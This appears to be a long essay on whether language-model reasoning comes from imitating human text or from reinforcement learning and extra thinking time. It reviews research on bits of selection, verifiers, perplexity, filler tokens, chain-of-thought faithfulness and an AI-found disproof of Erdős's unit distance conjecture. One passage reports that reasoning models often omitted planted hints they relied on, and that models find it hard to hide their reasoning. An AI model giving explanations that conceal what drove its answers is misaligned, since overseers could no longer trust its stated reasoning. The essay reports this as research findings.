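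Byrnes uses estimates like these to suggest that reinforcement learning might supply only 0.01% of the information even if it used half of all training computation, and that the changes to the parameters might be just as uneven. One commenter on the essay doubts the second point, because training on a successful attempt raises the probability of every token in it, much as pretraining on the same text would. A single bit of information can therefore determine whether training makes a large change to the parameters.

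Byrnes also argues from the fact that people can still mostly read models' chains of thought. Pretraining on human text necessarily produces readable chains. A verifier that checks only the answer doesn't reward readability, so heavy reinforcement learning should make the chains drift towards what looks like random tokens. They have become odd in places, but they are still far from looking random.

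The chains may stay readable for other reasons. Many versions of reinforcement learning penalize moving too far from the starting model, as Yue and colleagues mention, and this would preserve ordinary language whatever else the model learned. Human language may also be a good medium for working things out. A commenter adds that a mathematician's notes can be in plain words even when the insight behind them was not. Byrnes accepts that a model could develop some new concepts behind readable text, but doubts that it could be transformed while its text stayed readable. A teenager starting number theory could not read the notes she would write years later as a research mathematician, even the parts in words.

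**Bits of selection.** To compare the two kinds of training, Byrnes proposes measuring how far each one raises the chance of completing a task:

bits of selection = log₂(chance afterwards / chance before)

In a hypothetical example, a network with random parameters has a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of success. Pretraining and fine-tuning, which train it to imitate, raise that chance to 0.1%, and reinforcement learning raises it to 90%. The first increase is a factor of 10⁹⁷, or about 322 bits, and the second is a factor of 900, or about 10 bits. Measured in bits, imitation accounts for about 97% of the total increase.

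The result depends heavily on using random text as the starting point. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the chance of producing a particular 20-token answer at random is 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Most of the 322 bits could therefore come from writing a grammatical sentence on the right subject, which a model that is useless at the task can also do. The measure also changes little with improvements in reliability. Raising the success rate from 90% to 99.9% adds only 0.15 bits, although failures fall from one in 10 to one in 1,000.

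### What a few bits can do

For the 20-step problem, the same formula gives reinforcement learning about 65 bits, since the chance of success rises from 10⁻²⁰ to 36%. Byrnes replies that a long answer is also much harder to produce at random, so imitation's share rises too. The example also shows that a small amount of information in the parameters can have a very large effect on the results, because a model might make one improvement in how it chooses steps and use it 20 times in the same problem.

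Several commenters argue that some bits matter more than others. Pretraining teaches a model which pastry a particular bakery is known for, along with many other facts that don't help it solve equations. Methods for learning and reasoning can be far more compact than all those facts. One commenter notes that a complete reinforcement learning program takes about 500 lines of Python.

How companies divide their training computation is also evidence. Byrnes guesses, on weak sources, that about 20% of it goes to reinforcement learning. A company that divides it sensibly should get about as much value from the last unit of reinforcement learning as from the last unit of pretraining. The last units of pretraining may add little, though. Another commenter assumes that the avoidable part of the loss falls with computation C in proportion to C^−0.05, in which case ten times as much computation removes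 only 11% of it. So the division shows that more reinforcement learning is worthwhile, but it can't show how much each method contributed in total.

Two days after Byrnes's essay, the AI researcher Beren Millidge addressed the same puzzle in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026). Millidge observes that reinforcement learning often takes a model from barely managing a task to doing it almost perfectly within hundreds or thousands of training steps. Large gains can appear in as few as ten steps, although counting bits would lead us to expect slow progress.

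Millidge's explanation is that the bits carry information about different things. Pretraining on a 20,000-token solution would give the model 20,000 things to predict, but most would be matters of wording that don't affect whether the solution works. The pass-or-fail result is a single bit about exactly what the developer wants. Pretraining also contains this useful information, but the rest obscures it.

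This would also explain why training on one kind of task leaves performance on others about the same or slightly worse, and why the method needs a strong base model. A small amount of well-targeted information can adjust an existing ability but can't teach a language from nothing. Mid-training on suitable examples makes the model capable enough for some of its attempts to succeed.

As evidence, Millidge points to models that train by ordinary next-token prediction on their own successful attempts. They get far more bits per attempt than with reinforcement learning, but reportedly improve less. Another possible explanation is that they see only successes, while methods like GRPO also make the tokens in failed attempts less likely. *RL in Name Only* argues that language-model training, as researchers usually set it up, hardly needs the machinery of reinforcement learning. In its experiments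 with small Qwen models, repeated fine-tuning on both failures and successes did about as well as GRPO. If that holds for larger models, the verifier's judgment is what matters, and Patel was right that the two kinds of training differ little in form.

### AlphaZero

AlphaZero shows that a program can gain expert knowledge without human examples. It began with random parameters and the rules of chess, Go or shogi, and surpassed the strongest existing programs by playing against itself. Byrnes contrasts this with language models, which first absorb knowledge that people took centuries to create and then adjust it slightly. In Byrnes's view, nobody has yet shown a language model building a comparable body of knowledge through reinforcement learning.

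Millidge groups AlphaZero with the programs that learned Atari games from scratch, and attributes the slow progress of such programs to how little information rewards provide. They had to learn everything from rewards, often needed enormous amounts of play, and could get stuck when poor play produced poor data. A language model avoids most of these problems because pretraining has already given it a wide range of sensible things to try.

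However, AlphaZero learned from more than the result of each game. Before every move in training, it used its network to search through hundreds of simulated continuations, and the search usually found a better move than the network would have chosen without it. The network then learned to predict the eventual winner and how much weight the search gave each legal move, so a game of 80 moves supplied 80 detailed targets.

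In effect, AlphaZero learned to imitate a version of itself that used more computation on each move. Its training was partly prediction, but no person supplied the examples, and the targets improved whenever the network did. This is the clearest known case of extra computation becoming lasting ability. It depended on exact rules and a way to simulate what would happen next with little computation, which most subjects people write about lack.

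Something similar may happen in language-model training. One commenter on Byrnes's essay lists methods that the companies probably use alongside the simple form. In one, a model works on a problem for a long time and writes hints, solves the problem again using the hints, and then trains on that solution with the hints removed, so that it learns to do quickly what it first did slowly. In another version, a person supplies the hints, so more human knowledge enters through a stage that looks like reinforcement learning. Outsiders can't easily separate the contribution of human knowledge from that of reinforcement learning.

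### Copying a search and checking its result

If reasoning consists of moves and their timing, a developer could try to teach both by training the model to copy good examples of long reasoning. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) compares this approach with training that uses a verifier.

In their setup, a model may write at most H tokens. The copying method gets n correct solutions from an expert, which may include searches with wrong turns and backtracking. The verifier method gets no expert solutions, only scores for n of its own attempts. Each token scores 0 until the model reaches a correct solution, and 1 after that. If H is 1,000, a solution at token 400 earns about 600 points and one at token 900 earns about 100, so the score rewards speed as well as correctness.

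The theorem needs the base model to have two properties. Its attempts at a given problem must vary a good deal in their scores, and it must have a reasonable chance of producing one that is somewhat better than its own average. Under these conditions, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors,

shortfall from copying ≥ H/√n in the worst case

shortfall with a verifier ≤ H/n

The shortfall is the difference in average score from the best solver that stays within a set distance of the base model. If the number of examples grows along with the token budget, so that n = H, the formulas give √H and 1:

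| Token budget and number of examples | Shortfall from copying | Shortfall with a verifier |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1 |

Copying does worse than training with a verifier because correct solutions come in many lengths and styles. A model that copies has to learn the whole mixture, including slow searches that happened to succeed, and the examples don't mark which parts helped. A model trained with a verifier only has to learn which of its own attempts score above average, and variety in those attempts gives the verifier something to select from.

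Copying falls further behind in points, but the maximum score grows faster, so the shortfall in the table shrinks from 10% of the maximum to 1% to 0.1%. The theorem therefore proves that copying is an inefficient way to learn to use a large budget, not that copying stops working.

In experiments on mathematics problems with Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters, Setlur and colleagues controlled how varied the base model's solutions were. Copying did worse as variety increased, and fell further behind the verifier methods as the token budget grew. They also found that a simple method, which samples several answers and uses a verifier to choose among them, did better across a range of budgets than S1, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on another model's reasoning chains. Because this method used the verifier while answering the question, the comparison is weaker evidence about training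 than the Llama experiments are.

These findings can be reconciled with those of Yue and colleagues, who found that distillation extends what a model can do and reinforcement learning doesn't. Yue's distilled models had a much stronger teacher, while the theorem applies only when the expert stays fairly close to the base model and the base model already produces better-than-average attempts. Both papers are compatible with a verifier making good use of the variety already in a model's attempts, and with a stronger model's solutions adding something the model didn't have.

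### Whether ability still tracks text prediction

Few of these experiments involve leading models, but in November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining losses of its own models back to GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that the techniques behind modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of data. Pachocki also proposes using perplexity to set shared limits on AI development, which prompted a debate about how well perplexity measures what a model can do.

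OpenAI tests each base model on code from its own systems that it keeps out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. GPT-4's loss corresponds to a perplexity of 2.5, which means it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens. A loss of 0.76 corresponds to a perplexity of 2.1.

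Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The new mathematical ability thus appeared together with much better text prediction, as Byrnes and Pachocki would expect.

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that before 2026, by contrast, the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although the models became far more capable. Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later training and the shift to reasoning models.

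Anthropic's chief science officer made a similar point in reply. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but points out that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning at all. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, lists Kaplan's figures, which combine OpenAI's losses with an index of ability that Anthropic uses internally:

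| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicted text better than the other three models and scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o. The reasoning model o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with nearly the same loss. Three Claude Sonnet models, versions 3.5 to 3.7, also had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. These comparisons are hard to reconcile with the view that reinforcement learning only makes minor refinements at the end of training. But they don't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of thinking time, because o1 and o3 write long chains of reasoning before they answer and GPT-4o doesn't.

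In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much later improvements contributed, using 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and fitted an equation that predicts a model's score from its base model's loss and its release date. Among models with equal losses, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models as a whole. About 52% of the progress therefore happened without any improvement in text prediction, with a range of 35% to 75%. The share was similar whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web pages or other text.

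That estimate concerns recent progress among models that had all been pretrained, and it uses release date as a proxy for everything else that improved, including distillation and the use of thinking time. It therefore doesn't show that half of a model's ability comes from reinforcement learning. Ivanov isn't sure that the estimate applies to the leading closed models.

The timing of past accelerations is rougher evidence. According to Epoch AI's *ai capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the index began to rise almost twice as fast in 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared and companies put more effort into reinforcement learning. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that it was mainly OpenAI's models that began improving faster then. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suggests that each company's jump came when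 it began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. The later jump could also have other explanations, such as AI agents helping to develop the models.

A low loss also isn't evidence that a model merely copies, as the list of primes showed. The loss doesn't measure what a model can do with more time, either. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI finds that chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't reduce a model's perplexity. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that in early December 2026, METR suggested that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. This could explain why OpenAI's loss suddenly began to fall faster in 2026 while broad measures of ability showed no matching change in trend. METR presents this as a hypothesis, and testing it would require measuring how much each model gains from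 extra tokens.

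## What extra thinking time changes in practice

Researchers can measure how much a model gains from extra tokens by keeping its parameters fixed and varying only the computation it spends on each answer. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, which tested five cheaper reasoning models on SELF-POT, a benchmark of 350 tasks: 60 competition mathematics problems, 100 programming problems, 160 everyday jobs in simulated apps and 30 jobs at a computer's command line. Each model answered once, then worked under procedures that allowed it two or four times as many tokens. A stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, answered everything once for comparison.

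Yang and colleagues used the extra tokens for further attempts and for having the model judge or revise its own work. They did not test the effect of longer thinking alone. A single answer in mathematics or programming could already use up to 131,072 tokens, so the models had room to think at length in every condition.

### Finding a right answer and choosing it

In one procedure, a model wrote three separate answers, read them all, and chose one. This raised mathematics scores by an average of 4.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 0.3 to 7.7. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash improved most, from 46 to 52 correct answers out of 60, while Qwen3-Next fell from 31 to 30. Opus got 57 right when writing only one answer to each problem.

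In programming, the same procedure lowered scores by 8.6 points. To find out why, Yang and colleagues split the success rate into two factors:

P(correct submission) = P(at least one candidate is correct) × P(the model submits a correct one, if there is one)

The first factor is coverage and the second is selection. GLM-5 wrote at least one correct program for 88 of the 100 problems but submitted a correct one for only 55, so its selection rate was 55/88, or about 63%. In 27 of the remaining 33, the procedure ended without a usable choice, which counted as a failure under the scoring rules.

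The researchers then tried other rules for choosing among the programs that all five models had already written. Programming problems often come with public examples, which are sample inputs with their correct outputs. A computer can run each program on these examples without using the hidden tests that decide the grade.

| How the submission was chosen | Correct out of 500 |
|---|---|
| One answer, nothing to choose | 419 |
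| The model judges three programs | 376 |
| The model judges; if it makes no usable choice, the first program stands | 437 |
| The program that passes the most public examples | 453 |

Keeping the first program when the judge returned nothing turned the loss of 8.6 points into a gain of 3.6, so the loss is weak evidence of how well the models write programs. Using public examples to choose a program worked even better, because they provide information about which program works. In 98 sets that contained both correct and incorrect programs, this method picked a correct one 94 times, and the fallback rule did so 78 times.

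Only 457 of the 500 sets contained a known correct program, so checking against the public examples found one in nearly every set where that was possible. A model that only imitates would gain from this check in the same way. The mathematics problems had no examples to run, and the models' own judgment added little. On 292 sets of answers, judging gave 186 correct submissions (again with a fallback) and a simple vote gave 182, a difference that chance could explain. Qwen3-Next had a right answer in 38 of its sets and submitted it in 30, but chose a wrong answer in the other eight.

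The extra attempts did not make the cheap model better value in mathematics either. At peak prices, Flash with a judge cost about 18 cents per problem, while Opus cost about 10 cents and solved more problems.

A reliable check can even make long thinking unnecessary. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* compares attempts with and without thinking on MiniF2F, a set of mathematics problems whose proofs a computer can check. One attempt with full thinking solved 34.8% of the problems. Several attempts without thinking solved 36.4%, using about a quarter of the tokens. The comparison favors the short attempts, though, because the checker could select a correct proof only when there were several attempts.

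### Criticism and revision

A model can also spend its extra tokens on criticizing its answer and writing a new one. Let p be the share of first answers that are right, r the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and d the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

change in score = (1 − p)r − pd

Suppose revision repairs 20% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of right ones. A model that starts at 60% accuracy gains 8 points and loses 3, for a net gain of 5. A model that starts at 90% gains 2 points and loses 4.5, for a net loss of 2.5. If r is the share of wrong answers repaired and d is the share of right answers spoiled, revision breaks even at a starting accuracy of r/(r + d), which is 80% in this example. Revision therefore helps a strong model only if it spoils very few right answers.

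In the mathematics tests, Flash started with 46 right answers out of 60. After criticism, it corrected 2 of the other 14 and kept all 46 right, a gain of 3.3 percentage points. One of the two corrected answers had originally hit the token limit. Qwen3-Next corrected none of its 29 wrong answers and changed one of its 31 right answers to a wrong one. Across both models, 43 first answers were wrong or missing, and criticism corrected only one that had been finished.

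Self-review made agents considerably less successful. When Flash reviewed its progress after every two steps of a job in the simulated apps, it completed 55 of the 160 jobs, compared with 78 without the reviews. Unlike a model revising a draft, an agent can't simply go back to an earlier version after it has sent a message or deleted a file.

### How much of the gain is length

The comparison of GPT-4o with o1 and o3 could not separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of longer chains of thought. Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* proposed separating them by plotting the scores of Anthropic's reasoning model Sonnet 3.7 against the number of tokens it wrote. The points lay close to a straight line when tokens were on a logarithmic scale, so each further gain of the same size took several times as many tokens.

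Ord then marked the score of a late version of Sonnet 3.5, the model that Sonnet 3.7 probably started from. The vertical gap between that point and the line is how much training improved the score at equal length. The rest of the improvement comes from moving along the line to longer chains.

| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer chains | Share from length |
|---|---|---|---|
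| MATH level 5, hard competition problems | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME, competition problems | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH, the longest chains of thought were about 30 times as long as the base model's. Two researchers at Epoch AI had earlier attributed about half of the gain to training and half to longer thinking. They credited training with any gain that the trained model showed with its thinking switched off. But even with thinking off, its answers were about twice as long as the base model's, and Ord's method corrects for that difference in length.

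These percentages are easy to misread. Ord thinks training teaches the model to use long chains productively, so most of the gain needs both the training and the length. Similarly, an extra hour helps a chess master more than a beginner, because the benefit depends on skill as well as time. On this reading, the figures are consistent with the evidence that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it already has. The trained model was only slightly better at equal length, but it could use many more tokens to get more answers right.

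The analysis covers one pair of models and three benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that the gains from reinforcement learning come largely with longer chains of thought, but disputes the predictions Ord based on this. Ord had estimated elsewhere that it takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the benefit of 100 times as much thinking. Much of that estimate came from the slopes of two OpenAI charts with no numbers on their horizontal axes, and better training methods can change those slopes substantially.

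Epoch AI also notes that the number of tokens needed to reach a given score falls quickly. On the FrontierMath benchmark, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to reach 27% in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. The first models to manage a task may therefore need a long chain of thought, while later models can do it with far fewer tokens.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* raises another objection. A model writes more to finish a week's work than an hour's work, just as a person would. If its cost stays at the same fraction of a person's wages, it has become able to do larger tasks without thinking harder about each part. Redwood suspects that this explains most progress during 2025, but illustrates the point with invented data. One reader suggested checking whether the cost per task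 was doubling faster than the time horizon. The objection applies to claims about progress on ever longer tasks, but not to the three benchmarks in the table, which used the same questions at every thinking length.

### Facts that a model has stored but can't use directly

Thinking can also help a model draw conclusions from facts it learned in training. A model that has learned "dogs are a type of mammal" and "mammals are warm-blooded" may fail to conclude that dogs are warm-blooded, although it does so easily when both sentences are in the prompt. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen, 2026) studied this by fine-tuning Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on thousands of short documents about made-up categories, so that the facts could not have appeared in its earlier training data.

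One version was then trained to think before answering, first on a few examples from a stronger model and then with reinforcement learning. Other versions also went through reinforcement learning but answered directly. The versions therefore had different parameters, but reinforcement learning alone can't explain the difference in results.

On questions that required combining two facts, the thinking version did about as well as a model with all the documents in its context window. It kept this advantage on a second set of made-up facts that were not used to train it to think. The main alternative method, adding the missing conclusions to the training documents, did not improve results on that second set.

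Extra thinking time gave mixed results on reversed relations. For example, a model that has learned that dogs are mammals may fail to list dogs when asked to name mammals. Thinking helped a great deal when the model could reach the answer through a series of other facts, but much less when it had to reverse a single fact.

Chaudhry and colleagues examined the hard case with fictional celebrities. The model learned a description for each name and then had to name the celebrity who fitted a given description. Without thinking, it failed even with 16 attempts. With thinking, it sometimes succeeded by guessing names and checking them, which let it recall in the direction it had learned, from name to description. When asked for the free-diver who swam with the mythical Kraken, it went through names it remembered, including those of an architect, a hoverboard racer and a novelist, and recalled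 each one's description until one matched.

This works only if the right name comes up and the model remembers its description correctly, and the results were well below those of a model with the text in its context. Still, it is a good example of something a model can do with extra time that it could not do in a single pass. The reasoning could be copied, since listing and comparing are ordinary steps that people write down, but the resulting fact never appeared in that form in the training documents.

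Thinking may help for reasons beyond its content. Chaudhry and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gekhman and colleagues, who found that thinking helps models recall even single facts, without further training. Part of the benefit came from bringing up related topics, and part from the additional tokens, regardless of what they contained.

### Whether the written steps do the work

If a model gains from extra tokens regardless of their content, the gain can't come from copying human reasoning steps. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) reported an early experiment in which a row of dots gave a model no benefit. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) then showed that transformers can learn to use dots, with suitable training, on problems whose parts can be worked out in parallel.

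Large models now do this without special training. Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, put dots or counting sequences between a question and its answer. These are some of their results for two openly available models:

| Task | Model | No filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall a number and add to it, such as Mozart's age at death plus 93 | DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 72% |
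| Recall two numbers and add them | DeepSeek V3 | 21% | 24% |
| Solve a short chain of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31% | 61% |
| Solve a short chain of equations | Kimi K2 | 18% | 36% |

Filler made of dots, counting or the alphabet helped by similar amounts, while scrambled sequences helped less. Filler placed before the question had no effect. One large Qwen model gained a little on a letter puzzle and nothing on addition, so not every model can use filler this way.

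The researchers also read the intermediate numbers from the network's internal states. When DeepSeek V3 solved equations with dots, the numbers formed across the dots in order from lower layers to higher ones, as they do in a single pass without filler. When it wrote out its working, each number appeared in those states just before the position where the model wrote it. The dots seem to spread one pass over more positions, which lets the network do more work in parallel but shouldn't help much with a long series of cup swaps.

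Brauer and colleagues then copied the internal states at the dots from one question into another. On the Mozart-style questions with 100 dots, the model gave the other question's answer 13% of the time, and that answer generally became much more likely. So the network uses what it computes at the dots. The dots contain no human step to imitate, and on these tasks extra computation helps by itself. Researchers are also deliberately trying to train models to reason without human words, and *Thinking Without Words* (2026) introduces invented tokens for this purpose.

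In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam (2025) trained transformers from scratch on problems with working from a formal solver. Some networks learned from correct working and others from working unrelated to the problem. The second group did about as well as the first, and better on unfamiliar kinds of problem, so the meaning of the steps evidently mattered little in those networks. Li and colleagues found the opposite with the five-item tracking task, where networks failed unless they could read their intermediate results back in. The likely reason for the difference is that some problems can be solved without intermediate results, which makes them poor tests of whether such results help.

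Networks trained on correct working can still produce invalid working, even when their answers are right. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) uses grade-school mathematics problems whose working a program can check line by line. On problems like those in training, nearly all correct answers came with valid working. Among correct answers, the share with invalid working was 0.5% for problems with 15 operations, 7.5% for 20 and 31.6% for 23. On the longest problems, either the mistakes often didn't affect the answer or the network reached it in some other way. In both cases, a correct answer is weak evidence that the network carried out the method it had copied.

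Some of what reasoning models write is probably only style. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) reports that suppressing words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively" in a model with 1.5 billion parameters shortened its answers by about 1,000 tokens with little loss of accuracy. The model had learned by distillation, which can teach a model to copy such phrases without learning when to use them. A larger model that had learned for itself when to recheck its work might lose more accuracy.

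Models also give explanations that leave out what influenced their answers. In one of several such experiments that Brauer and colleagues review, researchers planted hints in the questions, and reasoning models that relied on a hint often mentioned it less than 20% of the time. An explanation like this copies the form of human reasoning but is not the process that produced the answer. These cases mostly involve questions that a model can answer without its written steps. Emmons and colleagues, whom Brauer and colleagues also cite, found that when a task requires a chain of thought, models have difficulty hiding what they are doing in it.

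### When more thinking hurts

Extra computation can lower a model's score as well as raise it. Suppose every question has two possible answers, and a model is right 85% of the time on half of the questions and 40% of the time on the rest. With one answer per question, it scores 62.5%. Taking the majority of three answers raises this to 64.6%, but taking the majority of thousands lowers it to 50%, because the model then gets the first half right and the other half wrong. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which accuracy rose and then fell in this way as the number of calls to a model grew.

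A model that has found the right answer can abandon it later in the same chain of reasoning. Yang and colleagues also cite evidence that, past a certain length, one long chain does worse than several shorter ones with the same total number of tokens. Another study they cite compared effort settings for agents, and higher effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 combinations of model, agent program and benchmark. That count includes ties, so it shows that more effort often fails to help, but not that it usually lowers accuracy.

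More often, the extra thinking is just poor value. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) calculates that thinking made up a median of 94.7% of the cost of running reasoning models on its benchmarks. Moving GPT-5.5 from its "high" to its "extra high" setting on science questions raised thinking's share of the cost from 76.7% to 85.5%, and such increases generally improved accuracy only slightly.

### Puzzles that get too long

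The best-known claim that reasoning models fail on hard problems comes from *The Illusion of Thinking*, a June 2025 paper by Apple researchers. They tested models on puzzles that can be made steadily harder, such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The models did well on small puzzles but failed completely beyond a certain size. Their chains of thought grew longer as the puzzles grew, then became shorter near the point of failure, even though the models had tokens left. Telling a model the correct method hardly helped.

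Critics answered that much of the failure came from the test. Moving n disks in the Tower of Hanoi takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 15 disks take 32,767. At ten tokens per move, the list would be far longer than the models could write. Some of the larger river-crossing puzzles had no solution. When critics asked for a short program that prints the moves, models could write one.

These replies don't explain every failure, since some models already did poorly at around ten disks, where the full solution takes only 1,023 moves. But one wrong move spoils a printed solution, so LeCun's formula applies. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time will produce a perfect list of 1,023 moves only 36% of the time. Such a model fails to carry out a known method reliably over many steps, which is little evidence of whether it can find a method.

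The shorter chains are more interesting because they concern how models control their thinking. Cutting an attempt short can be sensible. A person facing 30,000 moves to write out by hand will also look for a shortcut or stop. It becomes a fault if the model would have solved the problem with more time, and length alone doesn't show which happened.

Newer results don't show the same drop. In *GIM* (2026), the average number of tokens that models used grew roughly exponentially with the difficulty of the prompts in a broad benchmark, and essentially every model reasoned longest on the hardest ones. The benchmark doesn't make a single puzzle longer and longer, so reasoning may still get shorter at some difficulty beyond its range. But the claim that reasoning models generally think less when problems get hard is out of date, since a model like GPT-6 Astra could not finish week-long tasks if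 it were true.

### Model time and human time

Andrea de Varda helped lead an MIT study that compared models' thinking with people's. Its preprint, *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, covered four kinds of reasoning, and the version published in 2025 covered seven tasks. Hu and Wang report that, within a task, the length of DeepSeek-R1's chain of thought had an average correlation of 0.57 with the time people took on the same problem. Across tasks, the correlation was 0.97.

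The higher correlation is based on only seven task averages, so it is less impressive than it looks. It shows that the kinds of problem that take people longer also take the model more tokens. The other correlation squared is 0.32, so within a task, about a third of the variation in the model's token count goes with variation in how long people take.

Vankov and colleagues objected that a correlation doesn't show that people and models find problems hard for the same reason. They also noted that models write at length about trivial questions such as 2 + 2, which suggests a learned habit of wordiness. De Varda and colleagues replied that the correlation concerns how much effort problems require, and did not claim that people and models use the same steps.

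Hu and Wang tested the wordiness explanation with arithmetic. They compared easier and harder versions of the same kind of sum, for example with and without carrying, and the models used more tokens on the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons. People were reliably slower at carrying when the sums were in digits but not when they were in words, and the larger of the two models showed the same difference. A general habit of writing too much wouldn't produce such a detailed pattern. The correlations also stayed almost the same at low, medium and high effort, although the settings barely changed the length of the chains.

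Question length doesn't fully explain the match either. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* used problems about finding the best explanation for something, and the larger model's token counts still tracked human response times after the researchers removed the effect of length.

The match doesn't hold for every kind of task. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) compares human response times with model token counts on 50 items made of invented words. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more on the items that took people longer, but there was no general match across the models. People probably hesitate over an invented word because of how its letters and sounds fit together, which has little to do with the number of reasoning steps. The lack of a general match therefore fits the view that a chain's length follows the steps a model needs. It isn't strong evidence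 against imitation, because people rarely write down how long they hesitated over a made-up word, so a model that learned from their text would have had little to copy.

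## Results that no human text contained

A model can't copy the solution to a problem that nobody has solved. Open problems are therefore a natural version of the test with a restricted training record, where the record runs up to the present day but doesn't contain the answer. It can be hard to tell whether a problem is really open. In 2025, an OpenAI vice president announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but according to Smithsonian magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years*, the model had only found existing solutions in the literature. That Christmas, two enthusiasts posted GPT-5.2's proof of another Erdős problem. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that a few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had resolved it himself in a 1977 paper.

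The unit distance conjecture is a much better case. Erdős posed the problem in 1946, most experts believed his guess was right, and many had tried to prove it. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved it (OpenAI, 2026). In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and seven other outside mathematicians shortened the proof, traced where its ideas came from and gave their opinions of it.

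### Points one unit apart

The problem is to find how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when there are n points on a flat sheet. With unit spacing, nine points in a row give 8 pairs, and a three-by-three grid gives 12. A finer grid can give more pairs, because points can then also be one unit apart diagonally. With a spacing of 1/5, a point three steps across and four steps up from another is exactly one unit away, by Pythagoras' theorem. A spacing of 1/√65 gives even more of these diagonals, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7².

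If the grid is too fine, though, many of these neighbors fall outside it. These are the counts for a 16-by-16 grid:

| Spacing | Neighbors one unit from a point far from the edge | Pairs one unit apart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 480 |
| 1/5 | 12 | 976 |
| 1/√65 | 16 | 912 |

Erdős worked out how to choose the spacing for any n, and showed that the number of pairs can grow as fast as

n^(1 + C/log log n)

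where C is a constant. The function log log n grows extremely slowly but without limit, so the extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better. The model's proof gives arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. It didn't say how large δ is, but Will Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians, soon showed that 0.014 works.

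A fixed exponent eventually exceeds Erdős's, but only for enormous n. If C were 0.5, Erdős's exponent would fall below 1.014 only once n had more than 10¹⁵ digits. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths* illustrates a small arrangement of the new kind with 1,345 points and 5,916 pairs, whereas a square grid of 1,296 points has 7,632 pairs. Nobody could have found the counterexample by drawing points and counting pairs. The exact growth rate is still unknown, since the best known upper limit is about n^(4/3).

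### One number system or many

Erdős's grid corresponds to a number system called the Gaussian integers. These are numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The point a steps across and b steps up is the number a + bi. Some ordinary primes split into two factors in this system:

5 = (2 + i)(2 − i)

13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i)

Taking one factor of each prime and multiplying them gives a step of length √65:

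(2 + i)(3 + 2i) = 4 + 7i

(2 + i)(3 − 2i) = 8 − i

These are two of the diagonals in the finest grid above. Each additional prime that splits doubles the number of combinations, so Erdős used more primes as n grew. But more primes also make the steps longer, which requires a finer grid, and the net gain is small.

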